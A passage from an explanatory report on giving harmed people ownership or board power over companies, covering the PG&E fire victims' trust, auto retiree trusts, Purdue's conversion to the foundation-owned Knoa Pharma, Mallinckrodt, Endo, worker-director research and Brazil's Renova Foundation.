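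The shares made the payments slower and less certain. Someone with an approved claim of $300,000 could collect $90,000 at the start of 2022, when the trust was paying 30% of each claim. The proportion rose to 45% that February, 60% in early 2023, 66% in April 2024 and 70% that October. The trustee could not safely promise a higher percentage before knowing how much the shares would sell for, and victims paid early had to plan their rebuilding around a total that depended on the stock market.

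Some of the delay had nothing to do with the shares. The trust had little need to sell them in its first eighteen months because it was not short of cash. At the end of 2021, it still held about $4 billion in US treasury bills and had decided only 36% of the claim forms it had received.

Owning shares also meant that a new fire or a large penalty could lower PG&E's share price and leave less money for the victims of earlier fires. In July 2021, PG&E's equipment started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres.

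Survivors campaigned for the rest of their money. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring regulators to explore how utilities could make up the shortfalls (Vasek, 2026, *Newsom signs law to help Camp Fire survivors seek full settlement awards*). Regulators must consider sources such as dividends and new contributions from shareholders, and may not recommend charging customers. Their recommendations would need another law to take effect (California Farm Bureau, *AB 2700 Advances to Senate Floor*). If PG&E's owners eventually pay, the victims will be better off for having sold, because with a quarter of the shares they would have borne about a quarter of the cost of their own compensation.

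In an appeal published in August, Newsom asked legislators to ensure that fire victims are "never again turned into unsecured creditors" in a bankruptcy (California Governor's Office, 2026).

### Votes that copied other people's votes

The trust could vote shares amounting to 9.9% of the company as it chose. It agreed to vote the rest in the same proportions as the other shareholders, an arrangement called mirror voting.

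Suppose the trust had opposed a candidate for PG&E's board whom 60% of the other shareholders supported. If the trust could have voted all its shares as it chose, about 55% of the votes would have gone against the candidate, enough to defeat them. Under mirror voting, only about 46% would have.

Mirror voting did not apply to matters "directly related to the natural environment or safety", on which the trust could vote all its shares as it liked. But shareholders seldom vote on safety questions such as how often a utility should trim trees or inspect its lines. They influence such decisions mainly by choosing directors, and the trustee also needed an oversight committee's consent to vote in those elections.

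The trust said in 2020 that it had no plans to change PG&E's board or management. Its spending suggests that it focused on claims: in 2022 it paid $56.8 million to the firm that processed them and $244,309 to a law firm for monitoring the state's utilities commission. The trust's stated purposes included maximizing the value of its assets but not making PG&E safer.

Many of the fire victims still lived near PG&E's power lines, so they had more reason to care about its future conduct than Manville's victims had to care about Manville's. But the 70,000 victims were only about 0.4% of the population PG&E serves. Even if they faced ten times the average fire risk, they would bear about 4% of the future harm while owning almost 25% of the shares. In the earlier model, owners in that position choose an activity level of about 9.3, much closer to the 10 ordinary investors would choose than to the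 6 that is best for everyone.

The model leaves out liability for new harm, which matters a great deal here. California makes utilities pay for fires their equipment starts, even if they were not negligent (Fortune, 2026). All of PG&E's owners therefore had some financial reason to prevent fires, even those who had never lost a home in one.

### What changed PG&E's safety work

PG&E changed how it operated while the trust owned shares, but there are much better explanations for the changes than the trust's ownership. In 2021 the company announced a plan to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, and it began setting lines in risky areas to switch off faster when something touched them.

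California passed its main wildfire law in July 2019, a year before the trust received any shares. The law created a $21 billion fund that helps utilities pay for fire damage if they take certain safety measures. It also set up a safety division at the utilities commission, according to CHEAC's *Legislature, Governor Finalize $26 Billion Wildfire Liability Measure*. PG&E must also submit wildfire prevention plans. The state's energy safety office approved its 2023 to 2025 plan, and the commission then ratified that decision, according to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026).

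A federal judge, William Alsup, was also supervising PG&E, which was on criminal probation from 2017 to 2022 for felonies connected with a 2010 gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. In 2019 Alsup ordered the company to follow the rules on clearing trees near power lines and to pay no dividends until it did.

The utilities commission approved the bankruptcy plan with its own conditions, including a series of enforcement steps that could end with PG&E losing its licence. It took the first step in 2021, after finding that PG&E had not given priority to clearing trees around its most dangerous lines. Outside scrutiny continued after the trust had sold its shares. In a report to the state legislature, Filsinger Energy Partners (2025) described eighteen site visits in one reporting period to review work such as line strengthening, vegetation management and equipment inspections.

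These authorities could give PG&E direct orders about trees and power lines, or withhold money and permission if it fell short. Any separate effect of the trust would be very hard to detect, and the trust doesn't seem to have sought one.

### The retired car workers

The trust for retired American car workers also received shares with limited votes, but it held some of them for much longer. Its beneficiaries were unpaid creditors whom General Motors (GM) and Chrysler had promised health care, not people the companies had injured. In 2007 the carmakers and the United Auto Workers union agreed that a trust would take over this obligation in return for large payments. Both companies went bankrupt in 2009 before finishing the payments, and the trust accepted shares in place of part of what they owed.

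For the GM retirees, the trust received 17.5% of the reorganised company's common shares, the right to buy another 2.5%, preferred shares with a face value of $6.5 billion, and a $2.5 billion note. These replaced about $20 billion that GM owed. For the Chrysler retirees, it received a note for about $4.6 billion, plus 55% of the company after allowing for shares that Chrysler's new partner, Fiat, could earn later.

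These stakes gave the trust little control. It had to vote its GM common shares in the same proportion as other shareholders voted. It could nominate one GM director as long as it kept at least half of its original shares. At Chrysler it chose one of nine directors, even though it was due to own most of the company.

The trust sold about 102 million GM shares for $3.4 billion when the company returned to the stock market in November 2010, but in early 2015 it still held about 140 million, slightly more than half of its original holding. Retirees' medical bills arrive over decades, so the trust could wait longer to sell than people who needed to rebuild their houses.

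Chrysler had no public share price, and the trust spent years arguing with Fiat about what its stake was worth. The two went to court over the price of shares that Fiat had an option to buy. Here too, the trust's most useful power was one that helped it sell, the right to demand that Chrysler prepare a public sale of shares. The trust used that right in 2013, which put pressure on Fiat to make a better offer. Fiat bought the trust out in January 2014 in a deal worth $4.35 billion, including $700 million that Chrysler would pay in instalments.

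A board seat did not guarantee that the trust's nominee would hear about dangers. In February 2014 GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. GM's compensation fund eventually linked the switches to 124 deaths. Some employees had known about problems with the switch for years, but GM's internal investigation found that nobody had told the board, which had included a trust nominee since 2009.

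The car companies are examples of how a trust behaves when it has long-term bills, a large stake and few votes. But the retirees' claims had nothing to do with dangerous cars, so these examples aren't evidence of whether injured people would make a company safer.

| Trust's beneficiaries | Stake | Votes | Held shares for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E fire victims | 24.6% | Free up to 9.9% of the company, and on safety and the environment | 3.5 years | Sold for about $7.24 billion |
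| GM retirees | 17.5% | Followed other shareholders, but could nominate one director | More than 8 years | Sold in stages, beginning with $3.4 billion in 2010 |
| Chrysler retirees | 55% | One director out of nine | 4.5 years | Sold to Fiat in a deal worth $4.35 billion |

### Paying victims without giving up the votes

One way to keep a trust involved is a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set time. The fire victims' trust agreed to lock-ups of 90 days in 2020 and 30 days in 2023, but these were meant to protect the share price while other sellers or Morgan Stanley sold their shares. A lock-up that gave victims time to influence a company would have to last for years. The fire victims could probably have accepted eighteen months, because the trust had billions in cash and was still assessing claims. A longer lock-up would have delayed their payments. It would also have achieved little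 unless the trust's terms let the trustee put safety ahead of the share price.

A price guarantee, like the one TSO Financial gave investors, would address the victims' complaint about risk. If PG&E had guaranteed $14.15 a share on each sale, it would have owed the trust more than $80 million after the first sale. If the guarantee had covered all nine sales together, PG&E would have owed nothing, because the average price was about $15.16. With either guarantee, the trust could have promised higher payments sooner, provided PG&E stayed solvent. But a guarantee also makes it easier to sell early. If the trust kept its votes until it sold, it would gain from risky decisions that succeeded and lose little from those that failed, which is a poor incentive for a shareholder that is supposed to make the company more careful.

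The most promising way to change a company's conduct is to separate voting rights from financial rights. A victims' fund could sell ordinary shares at the best available price, while another body kept a special share with power over safety but no right to profits. In PG&E's case, the right to vote freely on safety could then have survived the sale, and people living near the power lines could have chosen who used it.

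This creates the opposite of the problem that trusts usually have. In the earlier model, people who bear some of the harm and receive none of the profit want the company to stop altogether. At a utility, they might demand precautions that cost customers far more than they were worth. The special share would therefore need narrow powers, such as appointing one director, ordering an independent inspection or blocking cuts to agreed safety work. Even then, investors would probably pay less for a company in which someone else could overrule them, so the victims would give up part of their compensation for this influence.

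## Opioid bankruptcies: putting the company under a public purpose

When Purdue Pharma left bankruptcy in May 2026, a new non-profit foundation took all the votes in its successor, Knoa Pharma, while trusts for states, local governments and Native American tribes became entitled to part of Knoa's spare cash. Knoa also has a stated public purpose, and a court order limits how it sells opioids. Unlike Manville, Knoa still makes the kind of product that did the harm, so its new owner can correct how the company handles that product.

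### Two guilty pleas

In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about how addictive OxyContin was. The company and three executives paid about $634 million. Purdue also accepted five years of outside compliance checks but could keep promoting the drug to doctors.

In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies. Prosecutors said one of the conspiracies ran from May 2007, the month of the first plea, to at least March 2017, so Purdue was breaking the law throughout the five years of checks.

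The second plea and a related civil settlement gave the federal government claims of about $8.3 billion, including a $2 billion forfeiture. Purdue had no prospect of paying this total. The government agreed to reduce the forfeiture by up to $1.775 billion to reflect money that Purdue's bankruptcy plan gave to states, tribes and local governments, provided that Purdue became a public benefit company or a similar entity. The idea of a public purpose therefore came partly from federal prosecutors.

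Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, had already withdrawn about $11 billion over a decade, roughly three quarters of the company's assets, according to the Supreme Court. Owners who do this have less to lose if a court takes their shares. Most of the money in the final settlement had to come from the family's other wealth. Knobbe Martens' *Purdue Pharma's $7.4 Billion Chapter 11 Plan Formally Approved* attributes $6.5 billion to the Sacklers and $900 million to Purdue.

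### How the Supreme Court changed the deal

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, facing about 2,600 lawsuits. The Sacklers had agreed in outline to give up the company and pay several billion dollars. In return, they wanted protection from future opioid lawsuits, although they were not bankrupt themselves. The first plan would have ended claims against them, including those of people who did not consent.

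A bankruptcy judge approved that plan in September 2021. A district court overturned the approval in December, and an appeals court restored it in May 2023. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four, ruling that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants agree.

The family's offer grew as the case went on, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation* (2025).

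| Stage | Sackler payments | Who would lose the right to sue the Sacklers |
|---|---|---|
| Outline deal, 2019 | $3 billion | Still under negotiation |
| First plan, 2021 | About $4.3 billion | All opioid claimants |
| Revised first plan, 2022 | $5.5 billion to $6 billion | All opioid claimants |
| Final plan, 2025 | $6.5 billion to $7 billion over 15 years | Only claimants who agreed |

The increases fit Rave's argument that injured people have more bargaining power when they control their own claims. The 2022 increase came after eight states and the District of Columbia appealed, and the last one came after the Supreme Court took away the family's main benefit from the deal.

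Judge Sean Lane approved the final plan on 18 November 2025. According to NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor*, Purdue's criminal sentencing in the last week of April 2026 removed the remaining obstacle. The plan took effect on 1 May.

### Where the money goes

Nine trusts handle most of the money. Individual victims will receive up to $865 million, and their trust received about $815 million of that on the first day, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026). The $865 million is about 12% of the $7.4 billion settlement. To qualify, victims must show that they used one of the prescription opioids the plan covers. If all the roughly 58,000 people who voted as injured individuals qualified, and nobody else did, the average would be about $15,000 before legal fees and other deductions.

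Most of the rest goes to governments for treating and preventing addiction. Hartford Business Journal's *Purdue Pharma dissolved as $7.4B opioid settlement takes effect* reports that Connecticut, for example, will receive $64 million, and that the trusts should distribute much of the funding within three years.

People who gave up their claims against the Sacklers receive an extra payment. Those who kept their claims can now sue the family, as Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026) confirms. But the Sacklers can subtract some of their costs in these lawsuits from what they owe under the settlement, and the trusts had to hold $200 million in reserve. People who settled may therefore help pay for the family's defence in these lawsuits.

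More than 99% of the creditors who voted supported the plan. The only objections argued at trial came from a few people without lawyers, many of whom thought the plan was too lenient on the Sacklers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. We can learn little from the vote about what victims thought of Knoa, because they had to accept or reject the whole plan, including their own compensation.

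### Who controls Knoa

Purdue Pharma's *Eighteenth Amended Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2025) gives the Knoa Foundation all the company's votes and ownership interests. The states that joined the settlement chose the foundation's first three trustees and Knoa's first directors. A committee of governments and other claimants had to consent to these choices, and Purdue and the official creditors' committee had a right to give their views. The plan reserves no seat on either board for a victim.

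The trustees are a former head of Johns Hopkins' medical school, a former director of the White House drug policy office and a co-founder of a New York anti-poverty charity. Knoa's board began with four of the five directors the plan calls for, with experience in drug development, compliance, personnel and auditing. Knoa Pharma (2026) announced at its launch that none of the trustees or directors had worked with Purdue before. The interim chief executive, however, had been Purdue's chief legal officer. In July the company replaced him with Michael Goettler, who had previously run the drug company Viatris (Knoa Pharma, 2026).

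Under the foundation's oversight, the directors decide which products Knoa sells, how much it spends on public health and whether to sell the business. Each year Knoa must pay part of its spare cash to the foundation and part to governments. The governments' part is split between a trust for states and local governments, which gets 96.7%, and a trust for tribes, which gets 3.3%.

This arrangement avoids a problem that affected the Manville and PG&E trusts, whose trustees had a duty to get as much money as they could for people already injured. The Knoa Foundation's trustees have no such duty. One of them may also be a trustee of the main fund that collects money for Purdue's creditors, but the plan frees that person from any duty to those creditors when acting for the foundation.

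### What the purpose clause requires

Knoa's purpose clause requires its directors to balance three things: the interest of governments and other beneficiaries in getting money and help to deal with the opioid crisis, the effective use of the company's assets to address it, and the interests of other people whom the company significantly affects. The directors don't have to maximise sales or profits.

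The clause protects directors who give up profit for the public's benefit. If they sell overdose treatments at cost, the foundation can't complain merely that they could have charged more. But the clause has no rule for choosing between its aims when they conflict. Selling more painkillers would bring in more money for treating addiction but might also cause more addiction. A director could cite the clause to support either raising or lowering sales.

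Enforcing such a clause is difficult. Under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, for example, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the company's interests properly. The foundation is Knoa's only owner, so only it could enforce a purpose clause this way. The plan also protects individual directors from liability unless they commit fraud or deliberate misconduct, or act in bad faith.

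The foundation does not have to prove anything in court to replace directors who neglect the public purpose, so the purpose clause is stronger than it would be at a company with ordinary investors. If the foundation sold Knoa, the new owner might care much less about that purpose. The plan binds any buyer of the opioid business to the court order on conduct and to some governance rules, but it does not expressly bind them to the purpose clause.

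### The ban on promotion

The court order bars Knoa from marketing its opioids and restricts lobbying and the use of opioid sales figures, according to the New York Attorney General (2025). Orders of this kind usually forbid a company to pay or discipline employees based on how much opioid it sells. Knoa can still make the drugs and fill orders for them.

An independent monitor, former Montana governor Steve Bullock, checks whether Knoa complies. He did the same job at Purdue during the bankruptcy. He can inspect Knoa's records, must publish a report every quarter, and can ask the bankruptcy court for help doing his job. Knoa pays for his work.

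An outsider can check a ban on promotion fairly easily, because any sales visit to a doctor to promote an opioid breaks it. In 2007 Purdue promised only to promote its drugs honestly, so a monitor would have needed to know what its representatives told doctors in thousands of private conversations.

The plan also requires a public archive of more than 40 million documents, including some that Purdue's lawyers had kept confidential. The archive may help officials and researchers recognise similar marketing by other companies, though it does not restrict Knoa.

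### Should states profit from opioids?

In October 2020, 25 attorneys general asked the federal government to drop its support for turning Purdue into a public benefit company. They argued that governments should not have special ties to an opioid business, and that Purdue should be sold to a private buyer so that officials could enforce the law against it as they would against any other company.

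Purdue and its supporters replied that a private buyer would be worse, because it would want to sell as many opioids as the law allowed and have little reason to supply addiction treatments without a profit.

The attorneys general had good reason to worry about mixed motives. States that received tobacco payments later helped protect cigarette makers, even as they raised taxes on smoking. In the earlier model, if governments received all of Knoa's profit and bore a fifth of the harm from its products, they would do best financially at an activity level of 9.2, not far below the 10 that ordinary owners prefer.

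A sale would still have put opioid money into public budgets, because a buyer pays for the profits it expects to make. If a buyer expected to earn $50 million a year from Purdue's drugs and paid $300 million for the business, the states would have received their money from future opioid sales in advance. The advantage of a sale is that the states would no longer have a reason to protect the company.

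Purdue's reply was also weak because a court can bind a private buyer to the same ban on promotion. The buyer would have more reason than a foundation to look for gaps in the order, but it could not send sales representatives to persuade doctors to prescribe more.

The first plan was a compromise between these positions. Trusts for governments and tribes would have owned the successor, but only until a sale due by the end of 2024. Attorneys general from 43 states and territories supported it, according to Purdue Pharma (2021). The final plan put the foundation between the governments and the company. No state pressed an objection to it, according to Willkie's *Purdue Pharma Confirms Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2025), though by then a state that held out would have put billions of dollars in shared settlement money at risk.

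States now have less reason to protect Knoa than they had to protect the cigarette makers. Most of their settlement money comes from the Sacklers, who owe the same amount however many opioids Knoa sells. If Knoa failed, governments would lose its annual payments but keep their claim against the Sacklers. The foundation's trustees, who hold the voting power, gain nothing personally from higher sales.

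### Mallinckrodt: a debt and some warrants

Mallinckrodt, one of the largest American suppliers of generic opioids, gave claimants much less influence. When it left its first bankruptcy in June 2022, it owed a trust for opioid claimants $1.725 billion, payable over eight years. The trust also received warrants, which gave it the right to buy new shares amounting to about a fifth of the company at a fixed price of $103.40 each.

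Warrants carry no votes until their holder uses them to buy shares, which is worthwhile only if the share price rises above the fixed purchase price. At a share price of $120, each of the trust's warrants would have brought a gain of $16.60, but at $100 or $10 it would have brought none. A warrant holder therefore has some reason to favour risky decisions, since a large success makes the warrants valuable and a large failure leaves the holder no worse off than a small one.

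Mallinckrodt's shares never came close to $103.40. In December 2022 the company bought the warrants back from the trust for $4 million, or about $1.20 each. The trust did well to sell, because the company's next bankruptcy wiped out its existing shares.

That bankruptcy began in August 2023. Mallinckrodt still had heavy debts, and lenders with security over its assets ranked ahead of the trust. Shortly before filing, the company paid the trust $250 million in a deal that cancelled everything else it owed under the 2022 settlement.

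| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Promised in 2022 | $1,725 million |
| Paid in June 2022 | $450 million |
| Paid in August 2023 | $250 million |
| Cancelled | $1,025 million |

The trust collected about 41% of what Mallinckrodt had promised, plus the $4 million. It also received a right to a further payment if the reorganised company's value rose enough. The trust had taken on much of the risk of an owner but had no voting rights. A large payment at the start would have served claimants better than a larger promise from a company with so much debt.

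Endo, another opioid maker, took that approach. Its secured lenders took over the company when it left bankruptcy in April 2024. The settlement with the states provided for up to $460 million over ten years, but Endo used an option to pay roughly $270 million immediately instead. The states gave up much of the nominal amount, but their payment no longer depended on Endo's survival. Endo and Mallinckrodt merged in 2025.

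| Company | Owner after bankruptcy | What opioid claimants got from the company | Limit on selling opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue (now Knoa) | Non-profit foundation | Cash, and for governments a continuing share of spare cash | No promotion |
| Mallinckrodt | Former lenders and bondholders | Instalments, most of them later cancelled, and warrants | No promotion |
| Endo | Mainly its secured lenders | Cash, much of it paid at once | No promotion |

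### Which part changed the company

All three companies accepted a ban on promoting opioids, although a foundation took ownership of only one. Claimants evidently don't need to own a company, or choose its owner, to get such a ban. These claimants had leverage because the companies needed their support to leave bankruptcy.

The order of events at Purdue supports the same conclusion. In February 2018, when it faced many lawsuits and the Sacklers still owned it, the company stopped sending representatives to doctors to promote opioids. The Sacklers had left the board by the end of that year. Soon after Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, the court banned opioid promotion at the company's own request, and it later added limits on lobbying and an independent monitor. All of this happened years before the foundation took over.

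The court order is therefore the main reason the change in marketing lasted, and the lawsuits are probably the main reason it began. Ownership and the purpose clause can't explain changes that came before them.

The failure after 2007 shows that rules don't always work, particularly when a company can still promote a dangerous product and its owners profit from every sale. A foundation can help by removing some of the pressure to get around the rules. It can also make a company do useful things that no court has ordered. For example, Knoa supplies overdose-reversal drugs and addiction treatments at or below cost, which an ordinary investor would be unlikely to choose. Purdue Pharma promised millions of doses when it announced the plan.

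Even the work on treatments began at Purdue during the bankruptcy, when the company needed its creditors' support. Knoa's directors can now decide how much of that work to continue. Their spending on it will be better evidence of what the foundation and the purpose clause add than the absence of opioid advertising, because the court would forbid such advertising under any owner.

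## Board seats for affected groups: what the evidence shows

At Knoa, states chose the first directors, but the plan reserved no seat for victims. A settlement could instead give injured people a board seat without shares. This costs the company little cash, and the group doesn't profit when harmful sales rise. However, the group's directors will nearly always be in a minority. Three of the Manville trust's trustees sat on Manville's board, but they were backed by 80% of the shareholders' votes.

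### What one director can do

A board appoints and dismisses the top managers and approves the company's largest decisions. On a board of nine, one director's vote settles a dispute only if the other eight split evenly, so most of her influence comes from what she can learn and say as a director. She sees the board's papers and can question managers about them. She can ask the board to discuss a danger it would prefer to ignore, or to wait for an outside report before it votes. If she is outvoted, she can have the minutes record her objection, which a regulator or court may read after an accident. Her colleagues know this, so her warning may make them more careful. She can also resign in protest, which embarrasses the company but ends her access to the board's papers and discussions.

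The law limits what a director can do for the group that chose her. In most countries she owes loyalty to the company as a whole. Suppose a town beside a chemical plant names a director, and she learns from a confidential report that a tank may leak. She can press the board to replace the tank, but she generally can't show the report to her neighbours. She has a strong argument for change if the company is breaking the law, because directors may not knowingly allow that. But if the plant's emissions are legal and profitable, her duty to the company may conflict with what the town wants. A public purpose in the company's charter would give her more freedom to take the town's side.

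Such directors can also be excluded from important decisions. Finnish law gives worker representatives the same duties as other directors but excludes them from decisions about wages, strikes, and the appointment and pay of managers. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that employee directors in France had limited access to board committees, where much of the detailed work takes place. A victims' director would probably have to leave the room whenever the board discussed the victims' lawsuits.

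### The evidence from worker directors

No studies seem to measure what happens when injured outsiders join a company's board. Researchers know much more about the effects of giving board seats to employees, who have a legal right to them in much of Europe.

Companies with worker directors differ from other companies in many ways, so simple comparisons can mislead. In Norway, companies with worker directors pay more, but *Do employees benefit from worker representation on corporate boards* attributes this to their larger size and higher unionization. After accounting for those differences, it finds that worker representation has little or no effect.

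A change in German law made a better comparison possible. Germany had required stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. In 1994 it exempted companies with fewer than 500 employees that incorporated after 10 August. Older companies had to keep their worker directors. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared companies incorporated just before and after that date. They also checked the results against limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, in case the older and newer companies differed for some other reason.

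*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) found that worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, on pay inequality within companies or on workers' share of revenue. The data rule out a wage increase of more than about 4%. The study also found no sign of what some economists had predicted, that workers would use their seats to take money out of the company and investors would respond by investing less. A summary of the 2019 version reported that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50% more long-term capital, but the 2026 article describes their capital intensity as only slightly higher, if it differed at all.

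Finland introduced a weaker right in 1991, for companies with at least 150 employees. Workers and managers could negotiate their own arrangement. If they failed to agree, workers could claim 20% of the seats on either a board or a management group, whichever the company chose. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies above the threshold in 1988 with those below it, before and after the law.

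Labour productivity rose by about 7% in the companies the law covered. The rate at which workers lost their jobs and became unemployed or left the workforce fell by about two percentage points, or 14%. Wages may have risen by about 2%, though the evidence is weaker. Finland was in a deep recession, so the effect on layoffs might be smaller in normal times.

These gains evidently didn't come from winning votes, since worker representatives most often sat on the management team, where they almost never had a vote. In a 2020 survey of 111 representatives, fewer than 5% thought they could influence strategic decisions about production, outsourcing or investment. Several described their job as carrying information between managers and staff. A manager who hears about a problem early can fix it, and workers who see the accounts may accept a painful decision more readily.

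Newer evidence from France is similar. A 2015 law required companies with at least 1,000 employees to appoint one or two employee directors with full voting rights. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) found that the share of workers on fixed-term contracts fell by one to two percentage points, from about 5%, with no clear effect on wages and no damage to company performance. Relations between unions and employers are much more hostile in France than in Germany or Finland, so the modest results elsewhere don't seem to depend on good labor relations.

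Jäger and Schoefer think the effects are small partly because shareholders can nearly always outvote workers. Even in German companies with more than 2,000 employees, where workers hold half the seats, the shareholders' side breaks ties. European workers also have unions, labour laws and informal ways of being heard, so a board seat may add little to their influence.

### Injuries and pollution

Most of this research is about pay, jobs and investment. The Finnish study also looked at workers' health and found no effect on spells of sickness. Sickness is a poor measure of workplace danger, since most of it has nothing to do with work, but this finding does not support the idea that worker representatives make a company safer.

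Changes to the whole board have had clearer effects on safety. In 2003 the main American stock exchanges began requiring that most of a company's directors be independent, meaning they have no close ties to it. *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang, compares companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. In the companies that had to change, the rate of injuries and illnesses fell by 9% relative to its average, and the likelihood of a safety violation fell by 17%. These companies also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. But the independent directors held a majority, and shareholders elected them. The improvement was concentrated in companies with more long-term, employee-friendly investors, so the directors seem to have done what those investors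 wanted.

Greater power for employees can also hurt outsiders. In *The power of the people*, Heitz, Wang and Wang (2024) compared American companies where unions narrowly won workplace elections with those where unions narrowly lost. After a union victory, worker injuries fell but some kinds of toxic emissions rose. On some measures, this pattern was stronger at companies short of money, perhaps because they paid for employee benefits by cutting environmental spending. Employees' and outsiders' interests sometimes conflict directly. In 2018, striking Marriott housekeepers demanded an end to a scheme that encouraged guests to skip daily cleaning for the sake of the environment, because it cut the housekeepers' hours.

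German studies are more encouraging about pollution, although they can't establish cause as firmly. *Works Councils and Environmental Investment* (2002) linked active works councils, which represent employees within a workplace, to more spending on the local environment, but generally found no such link for environmental damage further away. Bartosch, Nicklich and Jackson (2026), in *Employee Voice and Corporate Governance*, compared German companies and found that a strong employee voice was important in reducing their environmental impact. Employees often live near their workplace, so they may protect their neighbours from pollution while protecting themselves, but they are less likely to protect a stranger whose photograph their employer has copied.

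The best evidence that pressure on a board can reduce harm to outsiders comes from shareholder campaigns. In 2014 New York City's pension funds began campaigning for the right to nominate directors at companies they considered careless about climate change or at fault in other ways. Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma (2021), in *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing*, found that the plants of companies targeted over climate cut their toxic releases by an average of 13%, by investing in cleaner operations rather than producing less. Companies targeted for other reasons didn't make similar cuts. The managers were responding to a specific demand from investors who might be able to replace them, a threat that a director without shareholder support can't make.

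The productivity gains in Finland probably wouldn't carry over to injured outsiders. Employees know how the work is done, and managers need their cooperation every day. People who live downstream of a mine may know things about its effects that managers don't, but they can't go on strike. They would also want bigger changes than most employees do, since they earn no wages from the mine. The lesson most likely to carry over is that a minority can inform a board but can't make it do something expensive. One Brazilian attempt to give victims seats didn't even result in victims informing the board.

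### The Renova Foundation

On 5 November 2015 a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Mariana, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The mud killed 19 people, destroyed villages and flowed down the Doce river to the sea. The dam belonged to Samarco, a joint venture of the mining companies Vale and BHP.

In March 2016 the three companies agreed with the federal and state governments to carry out 42 repair and compensation programmes. A new private non-profit, the Renova Foundation, would run them with the companies' money, supervised by a public committee. The negotiators had barely consulted the people affected, according to *From restoration to responsive governance* (Maroun, Renshaw and colleagues, 2021), a report by a scientific panel that advised the foundation. The companies named six of the foundation's seven board members, and the public committee named the other. People from the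 affected communities had five of the 17 seats on a separate board that could only advise.

A second agreement, in June 2018, was supposed to correct this. It promised affected people two of the nine seats on an enlarged board and three of the 16 on the public committee. But the companies still chose six board members, and a decision needed only five votes, so the two representatives and the committee's member could not have blocked anything the companies agreed on. Their votes would have mattered only when the companies disagreed. If BHP's two members opposed a plan, for example, Vale's and Samarco's four would have needed one more vote to pass it.

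Even these two seats were hard to fill. Affected people first had to form 19 local commissions, with help from technical advisers. The commissions would send representatives to six regional boards, which would jointly choose the two board members. Maroun and colleagues report that the process stalled because prosecutors, public defenders, campaign groups, the companies and the communities could not agree on hiring the advisers. Without advisers, people struggled to organise or decide what to ask for.

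The Renova Foundation's *Participating Parties* page, which gives April 2025 as the end of the board president's term, lists both seats as still awaiting nominations. The committee's seat was also empty. The companies had therefore chosen all six sitting members, although the same page claims that "no party involved has control over the decision".

The foundation paid compensation to many people and helped make the Doce one of the most closely monitored rivers in Brazil. But in December 2019 prosecutors took it and the companies to court over the slow progress of the programmes. A year later, a judge was dealing with 13 urgent matters, including drinking water and the resettlement of destroyed communities. In February 2021 state prosecutors asked a court to dissolve the foundation, arguing that the companies controlled it. *The Renova Foundation as a corporate form* similarly describes the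 foundation as a flexible way for the mining companies to manage the crisis.

In October 2024 the companies and the governments signed a new settlement worth 170 billion reais (about $30 billion), including roughly 38 billion reais that the companies had already spent. It closed the foundation and made Samarco directly responsible for finishing the resettlement and paying individuals. Governments would receive 100 billion reais over 20 years and run most of the public programmes. These changes dealt with the complaint that the foundation was slow and gave the companies too much control over public work. They did not give victims a stronger position on a board, and groups representing victims complained that they had no seat in the negotiations.

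The seats would have done little to prevent another disaster even if the representatives had filled them and won every vote, because the foundation repaired damage from the collapse and did not run any mines. In January 2019 another dam, owned by Vale, collapsed at Brumadinho and killed about 270 people. A board seat could have helped prevent this only if it had been at Vale.

### Giving a seat real power

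The simplest improvement is to give the group enough votes to block a decision. If Renova's board had needed seven votes out of nine, its three outside members could have stopped a plan that all six company members supported. Like the special share suggested for PG&E, this power should be limited, or the group could hold up ordinary business until the company paid it more. It might cover only a few listed safety decisions, such as restarting a plant after an accident, and an independent engineer could settle disputes quickly. German works councils have similarly limited powers. They share decisions on matters such as working hours and staff monitoring but don't run the company.

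Representatives also need information and people who can help them understand it. A settlement could guarantee them a seat on the committee that handles safety or audits, and the right to question engineers directly. Guo and Wang found that workplace safety improved greatly when companies had to make their audit committees fully independent, which suggests that committee seats are worth bargaining for. The settlement could also let the director take safety concerns to a regulator without the company's permission. Otherwise, confidentiality could leave her as the only outsider who knew about a danger.

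The company should not control the money that supports the affected group's representatives. It could put the money for their advisers into a fund at the start, managed by the group, so that later disagreements could not stop the hiring as they did on the Doce River. The group should also decide whether its director keeps the seat and how much she is paid, because if the company decides, she has a reason to avoid annoying it.

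Finally, a settlement needs a rule for empty seats. Renova's board could make decisions without any of the promised representatives, so the companies lost nothing when the appointments stalled. A court could name temporary representatives after, say, 60 days, and suspend the board's power over the listed safety decisions until they took their seats. The company would then have a reason to help fill the seats quickly.

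## How the remedy compares with fines, consent decrees and monitors

The victims' seats on Renova's board stayed empty, so prosecutors and judges had to press the mining companies instead. Governments usually deal with corporate harm this way, by fining the company, ordering it to change its conduct, or making it accept an outside monitor. Giving victims a stake is harder to arrange, so it needs to achieve something these remedies can't.

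### What fines cost companies

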